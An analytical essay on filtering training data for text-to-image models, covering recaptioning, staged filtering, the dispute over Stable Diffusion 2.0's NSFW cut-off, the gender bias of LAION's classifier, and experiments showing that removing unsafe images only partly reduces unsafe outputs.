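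Recaptioning suits almost any trait that a captioner can see and name. In *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report*, ByteDance describes training captioners to identify style, layout and aesthetic qualities in professional terms, so that users can ask for a particular aesthetic and not just a high aesthetic score. Recaptioning does less to correct skewed representation. If most pictures of nurses show women, captions that state gender let a user ask for a male nurse, but the prompt "a nurse" still mostly produces women.

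Accurately captioning sexual images makes a model less likely to generate nudes nobody asked for, but makes requested ones easier to get. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on 95 per cent generated captions and still filtered out the most explicit pictures. Recaptioning can also filter images unintentionally. Qwen-Image's developers discarded captions that contained an apology for being unable to describe the picture. They had already removed sexual images, but a developer who hadn't would lose those the captioner refused to describe. The threshold would then be one that the captioner's maker chose for other purposes.

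### Broad data first, strict selection last

Most large image models train in stages, on small pictures first and larger ones later, and developers can use a different filter at each stage. Microsoft's Mage team gives an unusually complete account for its open model in *Mage-Flow* (2026). It started from about 10 billion image-text pairs, kept 1.3 billion, and tightened the limits as training went on. The last stage is supervised fine-tuning on selected images:

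| Stage | Images | Watermark score below | Aesthetic score at least | NSFW score at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | 1.2 billion | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| 512 pixels | 600 million | 0.3 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| 1024 pixels | 300 million | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 150 million | 0.05 | 6.5 | 0.1 |

Other developers also tighten their filters from stage to stage. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes an aesthetic cut-off that rises from 3.0 to 4.6. It also describes a quality filter that is not used in the first stage, keeps about 34 per cent of images in the second and keeps about 20 per cent in the third. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a last stage that applies the earlier filters again with stricter thresholds.

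Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights. A plain picture of an unusual tool that scores 4.6 therefore helps train Mage-Flow in the first stage, although it would fail every later filter. The later stages mostly change what the model draws by default. Their data contains few watermarks, so the model becomes less likely to draw one, but no stage trains it to unlearn them. The finished model can probably still draw watermarks on request. Unlike a conditioned model, it has no metadata input that users could set to get images like those in the broader early data.

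Strict selection at the end of training also reduces variety. Daras and colleagues compared their method with a model trained on everything and then fine-tuned on the best subset. The fine-tuned model had a slightly better FID, 10.27 against 10.61, but its pictures varied less, scoring 3.22 against 3.65 on a measure that roughly counts the distinct pictures in a set. When Qwen-Image's developers moved to 1328 pixels, a strict size limit would have removed too many images and distorted the mix of subjects, so they sorted the images into categories and kept the best of each. They also continued to train on smaller pictures so that the model would retain its general knowledge.

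Staged filtering suits low-quality images, because a model that can still draw an ugly picture on request does little harm. Developers remove sexual images earlier. In *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the filter for sexual, violent and offensive images runs in the first stage, while the filter for watermarks and QR codes runs in the fifth. JoyAI-Image's developers also exclude sexual images at the start, and *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes removing them before captioning. If explicit images stayed in until the last stage, the published model would retain what it had learned from them.

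An early filter permanently excludes the harmless images it flags by mistake, though. A staged schedule gives developers a natural point to add harmless pictures back after people or a better classifier have checked the flagged images, as OpenAI had in mind for DALL·E 2. *Mage-Flow* has no such point because it keeps the same NSFW limit of 0.1 in all four stages, so a harmless beach photograph that scores 0.2 never reaches the model.

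## Did the filter cause Stable Diffusion 2.0's trouble with people?

Long before Mage-Flow's developers adopted a cut-off of 0.1 for sexual content, Stability AI applied the same number to LAION's punsafe score for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. The cut-off caused a public dispute, as many users found that the new version drew people less well than the old one. In December the company blamed its filter and loosened it. This is the best-known case of a filter for sexual images apparently harming pictures of clothed people. But several other things changed between the versions, and Stability AI gave no figures with its explanation.

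### What the developers changed

According to Stability AI's model card, the developers trained version 2.0 from scratch for 550,000 steps at 256 by 256 pixels, then for 850,000 steps at 512 by 512, using only images at least that large. Each step used 2,048 images, so the network was trained on about 2.9 billion images, counting repeats, all of which had passed the 0.1 cut-off. For a version that generates images at 768 by 768 pixels, the developers added 150,000 steps with a slightly different training target and 140,000 on a subset of larger images.

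The model card for Stable Diffusion 2.0 warns that the model may not generate faces and people properly. This is poor evidence about the filter, because the developers based the card on the one for version 1, and the card for version 2.1 has the same warning.

Stability AI explained the problem in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). It said that the new dataset had greatly improved pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get similar pictures of people. The company had since adjusted the filter to produce fewer false positives while still removing adult content.

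According to the model card that Microsoft hosts for version 2.1, the developers started from the 768-pixel model and trained it for another 55,000 steps with the cut-off at 0.1, then 155,000 steps with the cut-off at 0.98. Only about 8 per cent of all the steps behind version 2.1 used the looser filter, but Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands and a wider range of art styles.

The company's explanation was that the filter removed many harmless pictures of people and that this loss made the model worse at drawing people. The developers could check the first claim by counting, but to establish the second they would have had to compare models that differed only in the filter.

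### What a strict cut-off does to a dataset

Suppose, with invented rates, that a dataset has a million images, of which 300,000 show people and 30,000 of those are explicit. A strict filter catches nearly all the explicit pictures, many of the harmless pictures of people and a few of the rest:

| Kind of image | Before | Share removed | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pictures of people | 30,000 | 98 per cent | 29,400 | 600 |
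| Harmless pictures of people | 270,000 | 40 per cent | 108,000 | 162,000 |
| Everything else | 700,000 | 2 per cent | 14,000 | 686,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 15.1 per cent | 151,400 | 848,600 |

The share of images of people falls from 30 per cent to about 19 per cent, and only about a fifth of the removed images are explicit. Images without people grow from 70 to about 81 per cent of the data, which would be consistent with Stable Diffusion 2.0's better landscapes and interiors.

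Suppose a looser cut-off catches 80 per cent of the explicit pictures, 1 per cent of the harmless pictures of people and nothing else. It removes 26,700 pictures, nine in ten of them explicit, and the share of pictures showing people falls only to 28 per cent. But 6,000 explicit pictures remain, ten times as many as under the strict filter.

A fall from 30 to 19 per cent doesn't obviously explain bad anatomy. At 19 per cent, about 550 million of the 2.9 billion images used to train the network would still have shown people. The kind of picture removed may matter more than the number. Suppose that 27,000 of the harmless pictures show a lot of skin, for example swimmers, gymnasts and dancers, and that the filter catches nine in ten of these and about a third of the other harmless pictures of people. It still removes 108,000 harmless pictures in total. But pictures in which the shape of the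 body is easy to see, counting the explicit ones, fall from 57,000 to 3,300, or from 5.7 per cent of the data to 0.4 per cent. The remaining data has plenty of faces and suits but few pictures that show how a shoulder joins an arm. This explains bad hands less well, because pictures of clothed people show hands too.

### How many images such filters remove

The example assumes a filter that removes 15 per cent of a dataset, and published filters remove much less. If people appear in a fraction $p$ of the images and a filter removes a fraction $f$ of the whole collection, the share of people can't fall below

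$$\frac{p-f}{1-f},$$

the value it takes if every removed image shows a person. This limits how much damage a filter can do to the share of people.

*MONET* (2026) describes a deliberately strict filter for a public training set. The filter used three classifiers for sexual content and removed every image that any of them flagged. This removed 1.19 million images, about 1 per cent of the pool at that stage. An earlier step had removed 1.29 million images that LAION had excluded from its own cleaned release, so safety filtering removed 2.1 per cent in all.

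| Filter | Share of images removed | Lowest possible share of people, starting from 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| *MONET*, three classifiers | 1.0 per cent | 29.3 per cent |
| LAION's classifier at 0.45, in Re-LAION-5B | 3.0 per cent | 27.8 per cent |
| OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2, which also covered violence | about 5 per cent | 26.3 per cent |
| The invented example | 15.1 per cent | 17.5 per cent |

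None of the three real filters could have cut the share of people dramatically. Stability AI's cut-off of 0.1 was much stricter than 0.45, though, and Schuhmann and colleagues report only the 3 per cent of images that LAION's detector flagged, with no count for lower thresholds. A filter has to remove at least 13.6 per cent of all images to bring the share of people down from 30 to 19 per cent. For Stability AI's filter to remove that many from LAION's data, more than three times as many images would have to score between 0.1 and 0.45 as above 0.45.

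The starting share of 30 per cent is also a guess, but a reasonable one. *DataComp* (2023), which presents another very large web image collection, reports that most images in a sample contain no face. Its developers also retrained LAION's classifier on the same data and chose a cut-off of 0.1 after comparing its decisions on 40,000 images with those of Google's explicit-image detector. Stability AI's cut-off was therefore not unusual, although scores from the retrained classifier may not match the original ones.

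### Whom LAION's classifier misjudges

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran LAION's classifier and two others on ordinary pictures that they treated as safe, so every flagged picture counted as a false positive. Two sets showed people, one from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and the other from MSCOCO, a standard image-captioning collection. Earlier annotators had recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people in both sets, and their apparent age in the first. A third set, of 11,685 pictures without people, served as a control.

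With a cut-off of 0.7, LAION's classifier flagged a single picture without people. It flagged 7.5 per cent of the GCC pictures and 2.1 per cent of the MSCOCO ones. The rates differed greatly between groups:

| People in the picture | Flagged in GCC | Flagged in MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 18.5 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
| Men | 0.7 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| Lighter skin | 8.4 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
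| Darker skin | 1.9 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| Aged 15 to 29 | 12.3 per cent | no data |
| Aged 30 to 64 | 3.5 per cent | no data |
| Aged 65 or over | 0 per cent | no data |

The classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men in the web pictures. If a developer filtered those pictures at a threshold of 0.7, the share showing women would fall from 36 to about 32 per cent. OpenAI also found that filtering reduced the share of women in its data for DALL·E 2. The figures for age are less certain. The table gives 1.2 per cent for children under 15, but Leu and colleagues write that this classifier misjudges children most often.

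To find out why the classifier flagged certain pictures, Leu and colleagues hid random parts of them and watched how the score changed. The score depended mainly on faces, especially women's faces, and less on bare skin. In one picture it depended on a woman's face even though a man wearing much less stood next to her. The classifier flagged few men, and many of them had traits that people associate with femininity. This weakens the idea that the filter mostly removed pictures of swimmers and gymnasts. It may have removed ordinary portraits of young women at least as often.

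Some of the flagged web pictures may have been suggestive, in which case the rate for harmless pictures would be lower than 18.5 per cent. Leu and colleagues note that GCC has looser inclusion rules than MSCOCO and may contain more borderline pictures. They couldn't measure how many sexual pictures the classifier misses because they had no reliable set of them.

They also report average scores. Because scores can't be negative, these averages limit how many pictures a cut-off of 0.1 could have removed. The GCC pictures averaged 0.106, and the 7.5 per cent that scored above 0.7 account for at least 0.053 of that. The remaining 0.053 allows at most another 53 per cent of the pictures to score between 0.1 and 0.7. A cut-off of 0.1 would therefore have removed between 7.5 and 61 per cent of these pictures. The same reasoning gives 2 to 32 per cent for MSCOCO and at most about 1 per cent for pictures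 without people.

The 40 per cent in the invented example is within the range for the web pictures and above the range for MSCOCO. If harmless pictures of people in LAION-5B score like those in GCC, and the example's other assumptions hold, the 0.1 cut-off reduced the share of images containing people from 30 per cent to between 13 and 27 per cent. The company's word "dramatically" is fair for a fall to 13 per cent, but a fall to 27 per cent is a loss of about a tenth.

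### How much of the removed material is harmless

In the example, about four-fifths of the removed images are harmless, a higher share than one real check found. *mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a large collection of web documents with images, reports a check of 1,000 images removed by two detectors for sexual content. Of these, 63.4 per cent were judged NSFW, so a little over a third were harmless. The check found no NSFW pictures among 1,000 images that passed. The detectors were not LAION's, and a cut-off as low as 0.1 would probably do worse, as OpenAI's strict filter for DALL·E 2 did.

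People also disagree about which images are harmless. For *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), three researchers independently labelled 12,932 images as safe, unsafe or unclear, following OpenAI's content policy. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47, which they call moderate; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their categories included hate, deception and spam as well as sex, so they may have agreed more on sexual images alone. Still, their disagreement under a shared written policy means that a false positive rate depends partly on who judges the images.

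A low cut-off doesn't catch everything either. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that, even after filtering on both image and text, about 130 million of the 12.8 billion samples in the *DataComp* collection came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as NSFW. This isn't a count of explicit images, since a picture from such a site may be a harmless logo or profile photo. But it suggests that a developer who accepts the losses of a strict filter still can't be sure of a clean dataset.

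### The other explanations

Users compared version 2.0 with 1.5, and more than the filter had changed. Podell and colleagues list the differences in encoder and autoencoder:

| | From 1.5 to 2.0 | From 2.0 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP gives way to LAION's OpenCLIP | same |
| Autoencoder | decoder trained further | same |
| Filter for sexual images | much stricter, at 0.1 | 0.98 for the last 155,000 steps |
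| Training of the image network | fresh start | 210,000 more steps |
| Users | unfamiliar with the new model | some weeks of practice |

The autoencoder is unlikely to have caused the trouble. It affects fine detail such as small faces, and the newer version reproduced test images slightly better than the old one.

Emad Mostaque blamed the text encoder for some of the losses. According to The Decoder, he told users that OpenAI had trained its CLIP on many celebrities and artists and LAION had not. Users had often ended prompts with "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a game artist, but the phrase no longer had its usual effect. Whiddington (2022), in *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work*, also reported that version 2.0 could no longer make photorealistic pictures of celebrities.

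The new text encoder could account for some complaints about people. If it hardly recognises a celebrity's name, the model draws a stranger's face, and a user may reasonably report that the model has become worse at faces. Portraits would also look plainer if users had relied on artists' names to improve them. But the encoder can't easily explain a badly drawn arm in a picture of an unnamed woman. Version 2.1 also used the same encoder as 2.0, and Stability AI wrote that many of the old prompts worked again in 2.1 and that the model could draw "people and pop culture" well, so the encoder alone can't explain the faults that went away.

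That argument has a gap, because an image network has to learn how to use its encoder, and more training could have improved its response to the new encoder's output whatever the filter did. The two extra stages of version 2.1 added 210,000 steps, or 12 per cent, to the training the 768-pixel model had received. Stability AI lists more data, more training and a looser filter as the differences between 2.0 and 2.1, and gives no way to separate their effects.

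Extra training alone should improve all subjects by similar amounts, while a looser filter should mainly improve people. The company reported that 2.1 kept 2.0's strengths in architecture and landscape and improved at anatomy, hands and people, which fits the filter explanation better. But this comes from an announcement with selected sample pictures, and a company that has just repaired a filter will naturally show pictures of people.

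Prompting habits probably explain part of the early reaction. Stability AI wrote that users were getting very good results within days as they learned new ways to prompt, and that negative prompts, such as "too many fingers", had worked especially well with 2.0. The model had evidently still learned a good deal about hands, because otherwise steering it away from badly drawn ones would not have helped. The filter could also have contributed. If pictures of people became rarer in training, plain prompts would more often give poor results, while careful ones could still produce good pictures. Version 2.1 also came out after users had some practice, so they may have judged it more kindly than they would have judged an equally good 2.0.

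These explanations predict different failures. The filter would hurt pictures of young women most and pictures of old men least, since LAION's classifier flags young women often and old men almost never. A weaker encoder would hurt pictures of named people of both sexes but not pictures of unnamed people. If poor prompting was the cause, the trouble would disappear when an expert wrote the prompts. All three versions have had public weights, so anyone who kept copies can check these predictions.

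### Other models

The SDXL user study, by Podell and colleagues, may seem relevant to this question because it compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Version 1.5 won 7.91 per cent of the comparisons and 2.1 won 6.71 per cent, so 1.5 received 54 per cent of the choices that went to either of these older models.

Version 2.1 had a larger text encoder and a better autoencoder than 1.5, so it is a little surprising that it did no better. Lasting damage from the filter could be the reason, but the study didn't report results for pictures of people separately. If 2.1 was worse at people and better at landscapes, an average over all subjects would hide both effects. The study also tested the repaired version, not 2.0. Nor did it compare 1.5 and 2.1 directly, since participants chose among four pictures and picked one from an older model only when they preferred it to both SDXL pictures.

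Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a small open model in the Stable Diffusion 3 family, drew the same complaint in June 2024. Users posted pictures of people lying on grass with tangled or missing limbs, and many blamed the removal of sexual images from the training data, which Esser and colleagues had described in their paper on the family. Stability AI acknowledged in July that the model had not met its community's expectations and promised a better one, then released Stable Diffusion 3.5 in October. The acknowledgement does not show that the filtering caused the problem.

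The case adds little to the evidence against filters, because Stable Diffusion 3 also had a new network, new captions and three text encoders, and there is no unfiltered version to compare it with. A larger Stable Diffusion 3 that the company offered through its own service had beaten SDXL in the ratings that Li and colleagues collected. If both sizes learned from the same filtered images, the filter can't be the whole reason for Medium's tangled limbs, and its smaller size or its training may be partly responsible. Any model whose training images show people mostly upright will also have trouble drawing them lying down.

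### A test that isolates the filter

A clean test would train models that differ only in the punsafe cut-off, with the same network, text encoder, autoencoder, captions, aesthetic cut-off, number of steps and random seed. The test pictures would also be generated with the same prompts and guidance scale. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design in *No Safe Dose* to study how unsafe training images affect unsafe outputs. They trained the same network for 100,000 steps in each run, changed only the mix of training images, and repeated some runs with a second seed to measure chance variation. They found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but their quality measures averaged over all subjects.

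To study people, such a test would need at least four versions of the training data:

1. images filtered at 0.98
2. images filtered at 0.1
3. the data from the first version after removing as many images at random as the stricter filter does
4. the data from the first version after removing only pictures of people, chosen at random, as many as the stricter filter does

The third version shows how much a smaller dataset harms the model, whatever is in it. Comparing the second and fourth shows whether it matters which people the filter removes. If the two models draw people equally badly, the number of pictures explains the harm. If the filtered one is worse, the cause is the loss of particular kinds of picture, such as portraits of young women, and adding more pictures of men in suits would not fix it.

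Raters who didn't know which model made a picture would judge it, for instance by whether the limbs and hands are right. Let $Q$ be the share of acceptable pictures. The harm that is specific to people is

$$\big(Q^{\text{people}}_{0.98} - Q^{\text{people}}_{0.1}\big) - \big(Q^{\text{other}}_{0.98} - Q^{\text{other}}_{0.1}\big).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the share of acceptable pictures of people falls from 60 to 50 per cent with the stricter filter, while the share for other subjects rises from 70 to 73 per cent. The harm is 13 points, made up of the 10 points lost on pictures of people and the 3 points they should have gained from the general improvement. Chance alone could produce a drop from 60 to 50 per cent in a small sample. To detect it four times out of five at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, raters would need about 390 pictures of people from each model.

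Training several full-size models to test this would be expensive. Version 1 took 200,000 hours of data-centre GPU time, according to Stability AI's model card. It would be much cheaper to start from the published weights of the 768-pixel version 2.0 and train two copies for 155,000 steps each, one on images scoring below 0.1 and the other on images scoring below 0.98. The copies would also have the same encoder, so if only the second improved at people, the looser filter would be the reason. Stability AI came close to this experiment in December 2022, when it had trained a model for 55,000 extra steps at 0.1. A third group of pictures, made with that checkpoint, would have shown how much of the improvement came from extra training alone.

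### Grading the claim

The filter very likely removed a large number of harmless pictures of people. The developers could see this in their data, Leu and colleagues found the same tendency in the same classifier at a much looser setting, and OpenAI had run into a similar problem with a different filter. Based on the available averages, the filter could have cut the share of people by a tenth or by more than half.

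Losing images of people probably made version 2.0 worse at drawing them. The best evidence is that loosening the filter was the only change in 2.1 aimed specifically at people, and the company says its images of people improved. The encoder, which had changed between 1.5 and 2.0, stayed the same in 2.1. The failure of OpenAI's GLIDE to draw people also supports this explanation, but OpenAI had removed all images of people from its training data. The case therefore doesn't show what happens when a dataset loses a third of its images of people and keeps hundreds of millions of pictures.

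It is unclear whether the filter was the main cause of the complaints. Mostaque attributed complaints about celebrities and artists' styles at least partly to the encoder, and some of the early disappointment came from old prompts that no longer worked. Stability AI had a reason to blame the filter, because it was the easiest thing to fix without building a new model. But the company had chosen to use the filter and had publicly defended that decision a few weeks earlier, so it also had a reason not to admit the fault.

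Even if Stability AI was entirely right about the cause, the fault lay in the cut-off of 0.1, not in filtering itself. The company still filtered version 2.1's training data for adult content at every step, and it considered that version's pictures of people good. Developers who want a model that draws people well therefore have an option besides dropping the filter. They can do as Stability AI did and remove only the images that the classifier is nearly certain are adult.

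## Does removing unsafe images stop a model from making them?

The dispute over the 0.1 cut-off was about the filter's drawbacks, but a developer who accepts worse pictures of people for the sake of safety also needs to know how much safer the filter makes the model. That depends on what the developer wants. One aim is clean defaults, so that an innocent prompt doesn't return a nude. Another is resistance to adversarial prompts, which people write to get unsafe pictures. The most demanding aim is a model that lacks the capability, so that nobody can get such pictures from it, whatever they type and whatever they do to the weights. Emad Mostaque's argument about children and sexual content requires such a model.

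### What the filtered versions still draw

Several research groups have compared the filtered versions of Stable Diffusion with version 1.4. Most used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues collected from real Stable Diffusion users for *Safe Latent Diffusion*. These prompts tend to produce inappropriate pictures, although only 1.5 per cent contain toxic language. The groups then ran the pictures through NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts.

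*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) found 796 pictures with exposed body parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a fall of 48 per cent. The fall was smaller for version 2.1, which had a looser filter. *MACE* (2024) reports 743 detections for version 1.4 and 586 for version 2.1, a fall of 21 per cent. More than half of those detections were armpits, bellies and feet. Without them, the count fell from 362 to 262, or 28 per cent.

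*Selective Amnesia* (2023) describes a blunter test, in which each model made 1,000 pictures for the prompt "a photo of a naked person". Filtering roughly halved the detections of exposed female breasts, from 1,389 in version 1.4 to 685 in version 2.1. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a less favourable result for 2.1, which produced about 12 per cent less nudity than before on one set of prompts but about 16 per cent more on another.

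Most of these researchers were promoting a rival method, so they benefited from a weak result for filtering. They also used different detector settings. The text encoder changed between versions 1 and 2, as well as the filter. Schramowski and colleagues point out that Stability AI filtered the images used to train its own network but not the data used to train the ready-made encoder. The comparisons show that the filtered models can still produce nudity, but not how much of the reduction came from the filter.

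### One network, seven collections

Friedrich and colleagues changed only the training images. They started with 7.94 million captioned, AI-generated pictures, most of them made by FLUX models. LlavaGuard, a program that checks pictures against nine categories including nudity, sexual content, violence, weapons and self-harm, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2 per cent. The researchers then made other collections by removing the flagged pictures, adding duplicates of them, or drawing smaller samples. They trained a network of 1.2 billion parameters on each collection for 100,000 steps, with 256 images per step.

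Each finished model produced 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial ones, and LlavaGuard judged the results:

| Images in the collection | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Generated pictures judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0 | 16.6 per cent |
| 7.9 million | 1.2 per cent | 96,000 | 20.6 per cent |
| 8.2 million | 5 per cent | 412,000, with duplicates | 25.5 per cent |
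| 8.6 million | 9.6 per cent | 829,000, with duplicates | 26.4 per cent |
| 1 million | 1.2 per cent | 12,100 | 21.5 per cent |
| 100,000 | 1.2 per cent | 1,200 | 23.5 per cent |
| 1 million | 9.6 per cent | 96,000 | 26.2 per cent |

The first unsafe images in the training data had the largest effect. Raising their share from zero to 1.2 per cent increased unsafe output by about 4 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 9.6 per cent added less than 1. This suggests that a filter that misses some unsafe images loses a disproportionate share of the benefit. In a further run, the researchers kept half of the unsafe images, which made up 0.6 per cent of the training data. On a sample of 4,000 prompts, 18.4 per cent of that model's pictures were unsafe, compared with 20.0 per cent for the unfiltered model and 15.6 per cent for the fully filtered one. Removing half of the unsafe images therefore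 brought only a little over a third of the benefit of removing them all.

The number of unsafe images in a collection usually rises with their share, but the experiment separates the two and shows that the share made the difference. The collections of 7.9 million and 1 million images with a 1.2 per cent unsafe share differ eightfold in their number of unsafe images, but their results differ by an amount that chance could explain (p = 0.145). The collection of 100,000 did worse, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety. Two collections with the same 96,000 unsafe images, one among 7.9 million images and the other among 1 million, gave 20.6 and 26.2 per cent.

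The proportion of unsafe images might matter only because it determines how often they appear during training. Every run shows the network 25.6 million images, counting repeats, so it goes through the larger collection about 3 times and the smaller one about 26 times. The same 96,000 unsafe images therefore appear about 310,000 times with the larger collection and 2.5 million times with the smaller one.

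To check this, the researchers trained the model with the 0.6 per cent share for twice as long, in a single run. After 200,000 steps it had seen unsafe images about as often as the 1.2 per cent model had after 100,000, yet 18.8 per cent of its pictures were unsafe, compared with 20.0 per cent for the other model. Chance could explain a gap of that size between two measurements, but the rate stayed between 18.0 and 18.9 per cent at all eight checkpoints in the second half of training, so the extra exposure seems to have made little difference.

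Friedrich and colleagues also repeated the 0 and 1.2 per cent runs with every combination of five training seeds and five generation seeds. All 25 results for the filtered models were below all 25 for the unfiltered ones. The filtered results ranged widely, from 11.4 to 20.1 per cent. In each published grid of results, however, the first row and the first column contain the same five numbers. This looks like a copying error, so the estimates of chance variation are less certain than they appear. A network three times larger gave nearly the same rates, 16.3 and 19.7 per cent.

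Several of the researchers had helped to build LlavaGuard, so they also used three other classifiers to classify the images. In all three sets of results, the filtered model was the safest of the full-size models, and unsafe output increased with the number of unsafe training images. Estimates of the filtered model's unsafe output ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent.

Felix Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX and also provided computing resources. An image-model company would welcome the finding that filtering doesn't harm quality, and perhaps also the finding that filtering alone can't make a model safe. The team has released its models, pictures and annotations to approved researchers, who can check both findings.

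### The residue after filtering

After the researchers removed every image that LlavaGuard flagged, about one generated picture in six was still unsafe.

LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe images. At least two of the other three classifiers flagged about 80,000 of the images that it had passed, nearly as many as the 96,000 it had flagged. Given how much the first 1.2 per cent mattered, the missed images could account for a few points of the remaining unsafe output. The researchers therefore trained another model only on images that all four classifiers rated safe, discarding a further 14.7 per cent of the collection. LlavaGuard classified 13.6 per cent of that model's pictures as unsafe, 3 points fewer than before, so missed images can explain part of the remaining unsafe output but not most of it.

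The training pictures were AI-generated, so the researchers also tried 1.5 million real photographs from the web. LlavaGuard flagged 0.94 per cent of these, slightly less than in the synthetic collection, and the researchers removed them. Of the pictures the resulting model produced, 23.1 per cent were unsafe, a higher share than from the model trained on the unfiltered synthetic collection. The researchers didn't train a model on the unfiltered photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the filter helped. That comparison would have been useful because Stable Diffusion learned from web images.

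The text encoder made a larger difference than the filter:

| Text encoder | Unsafe pictures, filtered data | Unsafe pictures, unfiltered data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma, the default | 16.6 per cent | 20.6 per cent |
| CLIP | 14.7 per cent | 18.5 per cent |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6 per cent | 13.0 per cent |

SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to respond less to unsafe meanings. With SafeCLIP, even the model trained on unfiltered data was safer than the default model trained on filtered data. But users of an open model can replace the encoder, which is a separate component. SafeCLIP has the same design as ordinary CLIP, so putting the ordinary version back might undo some of the safety gain, though the researchers didn't test this.

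They tested whether a single direction in the default encoder's output carried the unsafe meaning. They calculated the direction by subtracting the average embedding of safe prompts from that of unsafe prompts, then removed it from the encoder's output. This did not lower the unsafe rate, which was 16.8 per cent with the direction removed and 15.6 per cent without the change.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the image network probably composes unsafe pictures from safe ones, the ability that Mostaque worried about. A violent scene is easy to assemble from harmless parts such as a kitchen knife and a frightened face. Nudity seems harder to assemble from clothed people, but LlavaGuard still placed about 2.7 per cent of the filtered model's pictures in its nudity category. The network may have drawn on swimwear, bare backs and statues. The evidence for composition is indirect, since the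 researchers reached this explanation by showing that others were less likely. LlavaGuard may also be strict enough to flag some harmless pictures as unsafe.

If the explanation is right, it supports Mostaque's premise but weakens his remedy, because a model might still produce sexual images after a developer removes all of them from its training data. Reducing that risk further would mean removing the harmless ingredients too, as OpenAI did with GLIDE. Friedrich and colleagues did not test child sexual abuse material, and could not legally have done so, and they warn against treating their rates as evidence about illegal content.

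The residue is also easier to reach for someone who keeps trying. The researchers gave the filtered model 256 test prompts and generated 16 pictures for each. For 57 per cent of the prompts, no picture was unsafe, for 40 per cent some were, and for 2 per cent all were. The average rate was 15.6 per cent. If every prompt had had that same chance, Creţu and colleagues' formula predicts that

$$1-(1-0.156)^{16} \approx 93 \text{ per cent}$$

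of the prompts would have produced at least one unsafe picture. The actual figure was about 43 per cent, which means that the failures cluster on certain prompts. A user who has found one of these needs few attempts, and a user with a prompt that never fails has to change its wording.

### What the quality scores cover

The seven models had nearly equal quality scores, so filtering did not visibly reduce image quality. FID on ordinary captions ranged from 26.3 to 28.1, with 27.9 for the unfiltered collection and 28.1 for the filtered one. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt, ranged from 0.256 to 0.261, and ImageReward, which predicts human preferences, ranged from −1.23 to −1.19.

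This is weak evidence about whether Stability AI's filter harmed pictures of people, because the filter in this experiment removed only 1.2 per cent of the images, too few to change the share of people much. The collection that all four classifiers had approved would have been a better test, because it lost nearly as many images as the 15 per cent filter in the invented example above. But Friedrich and colleagues report no quality scores for the model trained on it.

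The synthetic training pictures are another limitation. FLUX and Midjourney had already learned to draw people from their own training data, so the network was trained on bodies drawn by capable models, in the poses and clothes those models tended to produce. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes a test of anatomy, such as human ratings of hands or limbs, so a modest loss of quality in pictures of people could have gone unnoticed.

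### What later training does to a filtered model

Developers rarely release a model straight after its main training. They usually fine-tune it first, often on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on Alchemist, a set of about 3,000 such pictures, none of which any of the four classifiers considered unsafe. Every model became less safe:

| Unsafe share of the original training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
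|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 per cent | 25.3 per cent |
| 1.2 per cent | 20.6 per cent | 26.6 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 25.5 per cent | 29.9 per cent |
| 9.6 per cent | 26.4 per cent | 32.2 per cent |

The filtered model rose by 8.7 points, the most of the four. After fine-tuning, it was less safe than the unfiltered model had been before, and its advantage over the unfiltered model shrank from 4 points to 1.3. Fine-tuning on safe images can evidently make a model less safe. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic in general, so they also generated unsafe scenes more convincingly.

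Their survey of 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026 fits this explanation. The share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Nudity stayed flat while self-harm rose steeply, perhaps because developers filter sexual images and pay less attention to other unsafe content.

The size of the increase is uncertain. The fine-tuning ran for 20,000 steps, an extreme schedule that showed the network each of the 3,000 pictures more than 1,600 times. When the researchers repeated it with the SafeCLIP model on different hardware, the pictures broke down into artefacts that the classifier wrongly flagged as unsafe. They then cut the schedule to 1,000 steps, and the share of images flagged as unsafe still rose from 9.2 to 18.6 per cent for the SafeCLIP model and from 15.8 to 24.5 per cent for the default model, so the effect does not depend on the long schedule.

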